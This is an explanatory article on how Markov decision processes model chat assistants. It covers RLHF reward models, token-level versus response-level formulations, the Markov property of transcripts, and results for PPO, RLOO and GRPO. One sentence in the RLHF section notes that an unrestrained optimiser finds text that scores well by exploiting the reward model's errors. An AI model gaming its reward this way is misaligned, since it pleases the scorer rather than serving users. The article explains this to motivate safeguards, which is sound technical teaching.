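# Where the Markov decision process fits conversational AI and where it fails

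## What a Markov decision process is and how a conversation is written as one

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the present state and the action. The model grew out of operations research and control engineering in the 1950s. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the equation behind most solution methods to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960, before reinforcement learning existed as a field.

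The MDP later became the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude then used reinforcement learning to shape how a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next fragment) answers its users. Lambert and colleagues think the method's main risk comes from this move from control to language. Control engineers can usually define success, but values in language are vaguer or harder to compute, and the optimisation methods have stayed much the same.

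### The parts of the model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) introduces the vocabulary of Markov decision processes with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state $s$ is the current temperature, and the action $a$ is to turn the heater on or off. The reward $r(s,a)$ is 1 while the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next temperature $s'$. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at rates the thermostat doesn't control. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. For instance, a policy might turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Training starts from a nearly random policy and shifts it towards actions that have earned more reward.

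The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Paek notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the user hangs up at any given turn. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

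An example with invented numbers shows what these functions are for. Suppose the heater adds three degrees per step, the room loses three degrees per step without it, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the rule above, a room at 68°F alternates between 68 and 71 and the reward is 1 at each step, so the value of 68 is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. At 65°F the reward is zero, but the room reaches 68 one step later, so the value of 65 is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the thermostat instead turned the heater off at 65 and then followed the rule, the return would be 7.29. Both actions give zero reward at that step, so only the value function distinguishes them. The problem of working out which of many actions led to a later reward is called credit assignment.

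For the best possible policy, the values satisfy Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An algorithm can start from guesses for $Q^*$ and apply the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle. This works only because of the Markov property, which gives the model its name:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

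Under the Markov property, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Whether the property holds depends on how the state is defined as well as on the world. If the heater is a radiator that stays warm after it goes off, two rooms at 68°F can reach different temperatures after the same action, so room temperature alone is no longer a Markov state. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state restores the property.

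### Dialogue systems with a few dozen states

By the late 1990s researchers were applying this model to telephone systems that talked to callers. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (1998), in *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies*, treated the design of a dialogue strategy as an optimisation problem that reinforcement learning, among other methods, could solve. Their later paper, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), describes any dialogue system as a sequential decision process with a state space, a set of actions and a strategy, but says it becomes an MDP only with additional assumptions about transition probabilities and costs.

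A fully reported case is NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, which Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) describe in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. The system needed three facts from a caller: an activity, a place and a time of day. Its state had seven features:

- whether the system had greeted the caller
- which of the three facts it was working on
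- how confident the speech recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed the value
- whether it had obtained a value
- how often it had asked
- which recognition grammar it had used
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

Only 62 states could occur. In 42 of them the system could choose between two actions, for example between asking an open question and a restrictive one, or between confirming a value and moving on. That makes $2^{42}$ possible policies, about four trillion.

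The system opens a call with "How may I help you?", and the user asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser returns the activity, place and time with high confidence. The system accepts the activity without checking, confirms the place and then the time, and reads out a winery. The reward is 1 at the last step and 0 at every other step. The name Lambertville is not in the state because it made no difference to which prompt should come next. The program stored it separately for the database query.

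To learn the transitions, Singh and colleagues had 54 AT&T employees hold 311 dialogues with a version that chose at random between the permitted actions. They estimated each transition probability by dividing the number of times a state and action led to a given next state by the number of times that state and action had occurred. They then solved the resulting MDP and tested its best policy on 21 other people in 124 dialogues. The share of calls in which the system queried the database with exactly the right three facts rose from 52% to 64%, a gain just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). A measure that gave partial credit improved significantly, but callers' own ratings of the system did not change significantly.

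The gain was also uneven. From a caller's third task onwards, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two tasks it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The policy was the best on average across the training calls, most of which came from practised callers.

The seven features captured some real information about callers. Across 1,000 randomly generated policies, the MDP's predicted values correlated with the rewards in the dialogues that happened to follow each policy, and the fitted line was close to the ideal one. This check reused the training dialogues, so it is weaker evidence than the live test.

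Paek was less sure that commercial developers could use such methods. Researchers had kept the state to a few variables, which limited what a system could talk about, and adding one variable meant relearning the whole policy. They nearly always set the reward by intuition, typically as a small penalty for each turn and a large positive or negative reward at the end, although the system's behaviour was very sensitive to those numbers.

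The hand-built design did not work for open-ended conversation. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a bot for the Google Assistant that talked about animals, and lists the difficulties: a massive state space, an action space that is in principle "unbounded", and rewards that are subtle to design. Language models turned the conversation so far into a list of numbers, which served as the state, and the bot chose at each step among a few candidate sentences. In present-day chat assistants, the state is the transcript, meaning everything the user and assistant have written so far together with any system instructions, and the action is free text instead of a choice among candidates. Singh and colleagues had dismissed using the transcript as the state, calling it an "obvious but impractical choice". Language models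 made it practical because they take the transcript itself as input.

### Where the reward comes from

A computer calculated NJFun's reward by comparing the database query with the task on the caller's instruction sheet. Most questions people ask a chat assistant can't be checked this way. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore describe text generation as an MDP without a reward function. The states, actions and transitions are known, but developers have to construct the reward from data.

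Consider a user who asks an assistant whether a two-day fast is safe. Most people who ask this are healthy adults, and a plain, reassuring answer with a few precautions serves them well. A few take insulin, and for them a fast on an unchanged dose can bring blood sugar dangerously low. Nobody can tell from the question which kind of person has asked it. (An MDP in which the agent has only indirect evidence of a hidden fact like this one is a partially observable MDP.)

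Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to supply the missing reward. It starts with a language model already trained on examples to follow instructions, and it has three steps.

First, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. For the fasting question, one answer might be a brief reassurance, while the other might start with a question about medication.

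Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives a number to a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

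Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$ over pairs of chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter.

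Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and an unrestrained optimiser tends to find text that scores well because of the reward model's errors.

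For whole responses, this problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use in *From r to Q\**: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers to the fasting question start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the trained model is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 7.4 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. The score already combines people's judgments of helpfulness and danger into one number. A constrained MDP would keep expected harm separate and set a limit on it.

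The early recipes used modest amounts of data. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used about 10,000 examples for the initial instruction training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### One exchange in three formulations

Suppose the conversation about fasting continues. The assistant replies that a short fast is usually safe for healthy adults and asks whether the user takes any medication. The user mentions insulin. The assistant advises against fasting without a doctor's guidance. Researchers have three standard ways to write such an exchange as an MDP.

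In the token-level MDP, each action is a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is". The state becomes "The color of the sky is", and the next choice may be "blue". The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this is unusual for reinforcement learning. The discount factor is commonly 1, because responses have finite length. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth exactly as much as one of 300.

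A contextual bandit is a one-step choice problem in which the agent sees a context, picks one option and receives one reward. Here the context is the prompt, and the options are all possible responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this view needs no transition function. Lambert explains that this is because, in standard RLHF, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the response to one prompt does not influence the next.

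In the turn-level MDP, each response is again a single action, but the conversation continues after it. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the full history plus the latest message from outside the model, which may be a user's reply or a software tool's output. The user's next message is the random part of the transition.

| | Token-level MDP | Contextual bandit | Turn-level MDP |
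|---|---|---|---|
| State | The transcript up to the latest token, for example the question and the first five tokens of the answer | The prompt. For the first response this is the question alone; for the second it is everything up to the mention of insulin | The transcript up to and including the user's latest message |
| Action | One token | One whole response | One whole response |
| Transition | Certain within a response: the chosen token joins the transcript. Between responses, the user's reply arrives as a block | None | Random: the response joins the transcript, then whatever the user writes back |
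| Reward | The reward model's score at the last token of the response, with the drift penalty spread over all tokens | One score for the response, less the drift penalty | A score after each response, or a single score for the conversation |
| End of the episode | The token that marks the end of the response, or a length limit; with several turns, the end of the last response | After one response, so the exchange makes two separate episodes | The end of the conversation, here after the second response |

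The formulations overlap. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a turn-level model of a conversation with only one response is a contextual bandit. Classical RLHF uses two of them, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction. Developers fit the reward to whole responses, as in a bandit, and then run an optimiser that treats every token as a separate action.

### Three ways in which a part of the model can fail

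Any of these parts can fit a conversation badly, and the misfit takes one of three forms.

An MDP has a fixed reward function, so the same action in the same state always earns the same average reward. Lambert and colleagues object that people's preferences drift with experience. If they do, an answer that suited a user one month may suit the same user less the next, and a model with a fixed reward and no record of the change is wrong about that user.

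An assumption may also be true only because someone defined the state to make it true. The radiator is a mild case, because an engineer can measure its temperature and test it as a predictor. If the state is the full transcript, the text of a conversation has the Markov property by definition, whatever users are like, because the state already contains every earlier message. This does not ensure that a training set holds enough similar conversations to learn from.

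The remaining form of failure occurs when the model needs a quantity that the available data cannot reveal. Comparisons between two answers to the fasting question can show which one people prefer and by how much, but not whether the better one is good enough to give, because adding the same number to every score for that question leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. If the people making the comparisons knew nothing about the user beyond the question, the comparisons also cannot show what share of those who ask it use insulin. More comparisons of the same kind would not supply either quantity. Someone has to ask users about themselves, follow up on what happened to them, or assume a figure.

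## The conversation history as a state

The usual argument is that a conversation is an MDP when the transcript is its state. A process has the Markov property if its state contains its whole history, and a transcript contains the whole history of a conversation.

Researchers seldom spell this out, because it follows from how they define the state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) includes the history in the token-level state, as do Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) in *ShiQ*, under the heading "LLMs are MDPs". *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) and *ATPO* (2026), a method for training models on medical dialogues, do the same for whole conversations.

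### Why the argument is valid

Write $h_t$ for the transcript just before the assistant's response $a_t$, and let $h_t$ be the state. Every earlier state is an opening stretch of $h_t$, and every earlier response is a passage in it. Anyone who has $h_t$ already has all of them, and receiving them a second time cannot change a prediction:

$$p(h_{t+1} \mid h_1, a_1, \dots, h_t, a_t) = p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

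The proof uses no facts about language or people. It would go through equally well if a random number generator wrote the user's messages.

The transcript also accounts for some effects of time. In a process of limited length, the best action usually depends on how many steps remain, so each step would normally need a different policy. Clavier and colleagues point out that a state made of all the text so far already includes the time. The model can therefore represent a user who loses patience after ten turns.

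The usual benefit of a Markov state is that it lets an agent ignore the past. Lecture notes from McGill University (2026) state a theorem that the best policy based on a Markov state is as good as the best policy based on complete histories. For the thermostat with a radiator, two temperatures can therefore replace a log of every past reading. If the state is the complete history, the two policies are the same, so the theorem doesn't justify ignoring any of that history.

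### What the definition costs

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, calls the whole history "always sufficient but not very useful" as a state, because an agent can hardly learn how its environment behaves as a function of entire histories. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, explains the difficulty through Bellman's equation. Written for histories, with $o$ for the next observation and $r$ for the next reward, it becomes:

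$$Q^*(h,a) = \sum_{o,r} P(o,r \mid h,a)\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a')\big], \qquad h' = h\,a\,o\,r$$

The history $h'$ on the right is always longer than the $h$ on the left, so a conversation never returns to an earlier state. In the thermostat example, by contrast, a room can go from 68°F to 71 and back to 68, and every visit to 68 improves the same estimate. Transcripts form a tree whose branches never join, because each transcript has exactly one predecessor. Two users who explain the same problem in different words stay on separate branches for the rest of their conversations.

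Using the conversation history as the state rules out the counting method behind NJFun, which spread 311 dialogues over 62 states. Sun and van der Schaar define the state space as all token sequences that fit the model's context length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Short openings such as "hello" recur across conversations, and developers can sample many responses to one prompt, but almost any transcript a few sentences long is unique.

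Defining the state as the full history also means that the Markov property can no longer guide what an agent may forget. Hutter considers a function $\phi$ that reduces each history to a summary. The summary is Markov if any two histories with the same summary give the same probabilities for the next summary and reward after every action. In chess against a fixed opponent, the board position is enough, and in classical physics, the locations of objects at two consecutive moments are enough. Each of these is a claim about the world that could be false. If $\phi$ leaves the history unchanged, the condition compares each history only with itself and cannot fail. The Markov property then holds by definition, and it gives no reason to keep "insulin" in a summary and drop "hello".

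*State-OPD* (2026) gives a reason to discard part of the history for agents whose environment receives only an action extracted from each response, never the surrounding text. The probability of a full history is the product of how likely the agent was to write each response and how likely the hidden environment was to react as it did to each action. The agent's factors depend only on the text, so they are the same for every possible hidden state and cancel out of any estimate of that state. A record of the task, the actions and the observations therefore supports exactly the same beliefs about the environment as the full transcript. A chat user reads the whole response, so in conversation the same proof would permit deleting only text that the user never sees, such as private reasoning. Deleting that text could still lose a plan the assistant had already worked out.

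### Generalising across similar transcripts

A neural language model turns text into lists of numbers, and what it learns from one transcript carries over to others with similar numbers. It therefore does not treat each transcript as an unrelated state. Researchers relied on a simpler form of this generalization before language models. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) describes a travel-booking system by Henderson and colleagues whose state was the entire dialogue history, coded as labels for what each speaker was doing. There were $10^{386}$ possible states, but the data came from only about 2,300 dialogues. Henderson and colleagues estimated values with a linear function of the state's features, and used supervised learning to keep the policy within the part of the state space that the data covered.

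The reply is correct, but it assumes that transcripts the network treats alike call for similar responses. Hutter's 2014 paper gives a precise version of this assumption. Even if a summary of the history is not Markov, solving a small MDP built from it yields a nearly optimal policy for the original problem, as long as a function of the summary can approximate the original solution. A summary can therefore support good decisions without being Markov, but it must merge only histories with about the same values.

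Whether it does so depends on the task. Hutter gives the example of a camera image, in which tiny details are irrelevant to driving a car but can distinguish an original painting from a copy. In the fasting conversation, "I take insulin" and "I take vitamins" differ by one word but need very different answers. Two versions of the original question may need the same answer even if they share hardly any words. Only tests on new conversations can show whether a network has learned which differences matter.

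Some training methods barely use the Markov property anyway. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the policy gradient, the direction in which to change a model's parameters $\theta$ to raise its expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$, and this holds even if they depend on the entire past. A program can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled conversations even if no state recurs. The estimate is noisy because it gives every action equal credit for the total reward. Developers often reduce the noise with a learned value function, which again must generalise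 from one transcript to another.

### An early test of the Markov assumption

In 2005 designers still chose the state variables by hand. In *The Markov Assumption in Spoken Dialogue Management*, Paek and Chickering considered the suggestion that designers add a summary of the history to the state. They thought this "merely avoids the problem", because designers usually don't know in advance which variables matter. Instead, they had a program choose the variables from data and tested whether models that make the Markov assumption earned the most reward.

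The test system was a speech-controlled web browser. In the simulated sessions, a speech synthesiser spoke a command such as "go back" over background noise, and a recogniser returned a ranked list of guesses with confidence scores. Some sessions contained only noise. The system could carry out the top guess, ask the user to choose among the top three, ask for a repetition or ignore the sound. A session lasted at most three turns. The system earned 100 points for the right final action and lost 100 for a wrong one or for giving up. It lost 75 for each request for confirmation or repetition.

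Paek and Chickering trained the models on sessions in which the system acted at random. They had more than 20,000 sessions for the first turn and more than 5,000 for all three turns. They then ran 1,000 test trials with the noise of people talking in a cafeteria.

| Model | What it could take from earlier turns | Variables | Decision-tree splits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Nothing | 80 | 903 | Worse than always carrying out the top guess |
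| First-order (the MDP) | The previous turn | 90 | 1,096 | Led for the first 500 trials, then fell behind |
| First-order, limited to variables that predict the immediate reward | The previous turn | 20 | 183 | Identical to the full MDP |
| Second-order | The previous two turns | 90 | 1,133 | Identical to the MDP |
| Second-order, limited in the same way | The previous two turns | 20 | 190 | Identical to the MDP |
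| Cumulative | All features so far, used to predict the total reward | 9 | 19 | Highest total reward after 1,000 trials |

The zero-order model failed because its state did not record whether the system had just asked for a confirmation or a repetition. The cumulative model's win is harder to interpret. It could include features from earlier turns, but all nine of its variables described the current utterance, so its advantage did not come from using more of the history. It predicted the total reward directly, whereas the MDP had to predict each next turn and then estimate the best policy by sampling possible futures.

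The margin was also modest. The models did not learn during the test, so the change in lead after 500 trials suggests that the difference was small enough to be obscured by chance over several hundred sessions. Paek and Chickering gave no significance test and warned that the domain was small and that other features might have changed the ranking. Their 2006 follow-up, *Evaluating The Markov Assumption In Markov Decision Processes For Spoken Dialogue Management*, again found that the cumulative approach did better in simulations with the browser. Both experiments used hand-built dialogue systems, so they are poor evidence about models that read a whole transcript.

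### Two meanings of "state"

"State" can mean everything the assistant has been told or everything that determines what happens next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that sees its current camera image but not its own velocity. The image alone is not a Markov state, because what happens next also depends on the velocity. Adding recent images helps, because the change from one image to the next reveals the velocity.

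Earlier messages are less reliable evidence about a user than recent ones. *STALE* (2026), which tests whether assistants notice that stored facts about a user are out of date, treats each message as a partial view of the user's circumstances, shaped by what the user wanted at that moment. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) similarly assumes a true user state that the system has to infer. For example, if a user takes insulin, it affects what fasting will do to them whether or not they mention it. The transcript can therefore contain everything the assistant has been told and still leave out something that determines what happens next.

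Because of these two meanings, researchers can model the same kind of conversation differently without either being wrong. *Iterative Policy Optimization* uses an MDP with the history as its state. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses a partially observable MDP whose state combines the history $h$ with a user goal $g$ that the assistant cannot see. Averaging over the hidden part turns the second model's prediction of the user's next message $x'$ into the first's:

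$$p(x' \mid h,a) = \sum_g p(g \mid h)\, p(x' \mid h,a,g)$$

The same formula works for other hidden facts. Suppose 4% of people who ask the fasting question use insulin, and all of them say so when asked about medication. If the assistant asks, the history model gives a 4% chance that the user will mention insulin, although the chance for any particular user is 0% or 100%. The 4% is still the right prediction for an assistant that has only the transcript, and no policy that uses only the transcript can do better than the best policy in the history model.

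So the history model can represent the problem correctly. But a transcript does not determine what will happen to a particular user, and weighing the danger requires the 4% figure, which the chat data may not contain.

### Missing text, stored memories and the end of an episode

A long conversation can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, and the software may then drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a sliding window of the last $K$ tokens as the state of a Markov chain. This works if each new token depends only on the window, which is true while a model writes on its own. But a user remembers messages that have left the window, so insulin mentioned only in the first message still influences what the user asks later. When the text is truncated, the Markov property is therefore again an assumption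 that can be false.

A summary carries the same risk but may also help. *LUMINA* (2026) notes that agents must work out their task's hidden state from the history at every turn, and that the history often contains more than they need. Its experiments include pruned histories and a perfectly informed helper that supplies facts such as the agent's current location.

The user's conversation continues after a cut like this, so the episode should too. If training starts a new episode at the summary, later rewards are not credited to the step where the model wrote it. A summary that omits the insulin then gets the same reward as one that includes it.

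Memory between sessions makes the episode longer still. When an assistant saves a fact for later, the benefit or harm comes in another conversation, after the usual episode has ended. To give credit for saving it, the episode would have to include every session with that user, perhaps over several years. Even all those transcripts would leave out some changes in the user's life between sessions, such as a doctor taking them off insulin. The state would at least need the session dates, because an old note about medication is less reliable than a recent one.

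The last hard case is a user who acts on the advice after the chat. In the token-level MDP, the episode ends before the user reacts to the answer. *Iterative Policy Optimization* lets the episode end after the user's next message, for instance when a signal indicates that no more messages will follow. If the discount factor stands for the chance of hanging up, as Paek suggests, that chance is the same regardless of how good the last answer was. None of these endings distinguishes a user who stopped writing because they decided not to fast from one who stopped and began the fast.

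A developer could keep the MDP by defining the final reward as the expected value of the conversation's consequences, given its transcript. This definition is sound, but the developer cannot determine the reward from chat data alone because transcripts do not record those consequences.

Some researchers have measured results outside the dialogue. Frampton and Lemon report that Tetreault and Litman trained a policy on a physics tutoring system in 2006. Twenty students took a test before and after working through five problems with the tutor. Tetreault and Litman calculated each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, then assigned a reward of 100 to every dialogue from the ten students who gained most and −100 to the rest. The tutor's developers could give the second test at the end of the session, but someone would have to contact a user days later to learn whether that user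 went ahead with a two-day fast and how it went.

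## Tokens or whole responses: where actions and rewards are placed

An assistant's action can be one token or one complete response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token-level MDP has 100,000 actions at each step, while a contextual bandit whose actions are 200-token responses has $100{,}000^{200} = 10^{1000}$. No algorithm can try each of these responses even once. Computing the exact RLHF solution directly is also infeasible, because turning the weights $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ into probabilities requires a sum over every response.

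Most of these responses are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases. "You should not fast" and "You shouldn't fast" give a user the same advice, but the model treats them as different actions with separate probabilities. When training rewards one wording, the other becomes more likely only if the network generalises. The drift penalty also applies when a model switches from one wording to the other, even though the meaning is the same.

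*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pretrained model given a prompt puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. But even three plausible tokens at each of 200 steps would allow about $10^{95}$ responses. Whether the actions are tokens or whole responses, training has to sample a few responses and generalise from them.

### One final reward gives both formulations the same gradient

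A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. Then:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the whole response is one action with reward $R(x,y)$, the policy gradient is:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

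If each token is an action, the gradient multiplies each token's term by the return from that token onwards:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The whole reward arrives at the last token, so without discounting, $G_t$ equals $R(x,y)$ at every token. The two gradients are therefore identical for each sampled response, not just on average.

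The drift penalty complicates this slightly because it applies to every token. The token-level return includes only the penalties from the current token onward, while the response-level formula multiplies every token's gradient term by a total that includes all the penalties. The two versions still give the same gradient on average, because penalties from earlier tokens are already fixed when the model chooses the next one, and $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] = 0$, so those penalties add only noise.

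Whether the action is a token or a whole response therefore makes no difference to the basic gradient. Differences come from what developers add to it, and discounting is the simplest example. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 200-token response receives $0.99^{199}$, or about 14%, of the final reward, while the last token receives all of it. RLHF normally avoids this by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

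A critic, a learned value function, makes a bigger difference. Subtracting its estimate from the actual reward reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. Many programs also replace part of the actual reward with the critic's estimate at a later token, which reduces the noise further but biases the gradient if the critic is wrong. A parameter $\lambda$ controls this trade-off. At $\lambda = 1$ the program uses the actual reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it relies on the critic's estimate one token later.

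A bandit formulation has no partial responses, so its critic can estimate value only from the prompt. *SPPO* (2026) trains reasoning models this way, with a critic that estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem.

Finally, token-level and response-level algorithms differ in how they handle old data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, often makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. A response-level algorithm has a single ratio for the whole text, the product of all the token ratios.

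### The case for treating the response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is a bandit problem that developers needlessly model as an MDP. Because the only reward comes at the end and the transitions are deterministic, the MDP reduces to two states, the prompt and the finished response. They recommend REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that uses the response-level gradient above and subtracts a simple baseline from the reward.

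Their best version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best one has an advantage of 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67. This provides much of what a critic would, without training a second network.

They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, using models with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference response from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

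| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Basic policy gradient with a learned critic as baseline | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The two middle rows give the closest comparison between tokens and responses as actions. They differ by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and their different baselines may explain part of that gap. PPO's much larger deficit has other causes. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in PPO, the reward fell steadily as the algorithm relied more on its critic. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

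The PPO result for the Llama model may also exaggerate the problem. The model's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens with PPO, against 60.6 with RLOO, so the PPO run may have settled on a poor strategy that better tuning would have avoided. The experiments are good evidence that RLHF on short responses can work without a token-level critic. They included no rewards for partial responses, so they do not test the effect of such rewards.

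### Reinforcement learning "in name only"

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to reasoning models, focusing on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage and divides each token's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length.

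Samineni and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this: that the state is just the sequence of past actions, and that every token gets an equal share of the credit. To simplify the GRPO objective, they drop the drift penalty, citing work that found it had little effect, and assume that the probability ratios stay inside the clipping range. The advantage is constant within an answer, so it factors out of the sum over tokens. The remaining update raises the probability of tokens in right answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones.

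In filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a checker sorts them into right and wrong, and the model trains on the sorted answers before writing new ones. One version gives right and wrong answers equal weight. GRPO instead weights right answers by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong ones by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers in the group that are right. With 4 right answers out of 16, a right answer has a weight of 1.73 and a wrong one 0.58. The two methods are closely related, and only experiments can show whether their differences matter.

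The tests used school arithmetic (GSM8K), a number puzzle called Countdown and a harder set of maths problems (MATH-500). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
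| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 after training on GSM8K | 34.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not reported |

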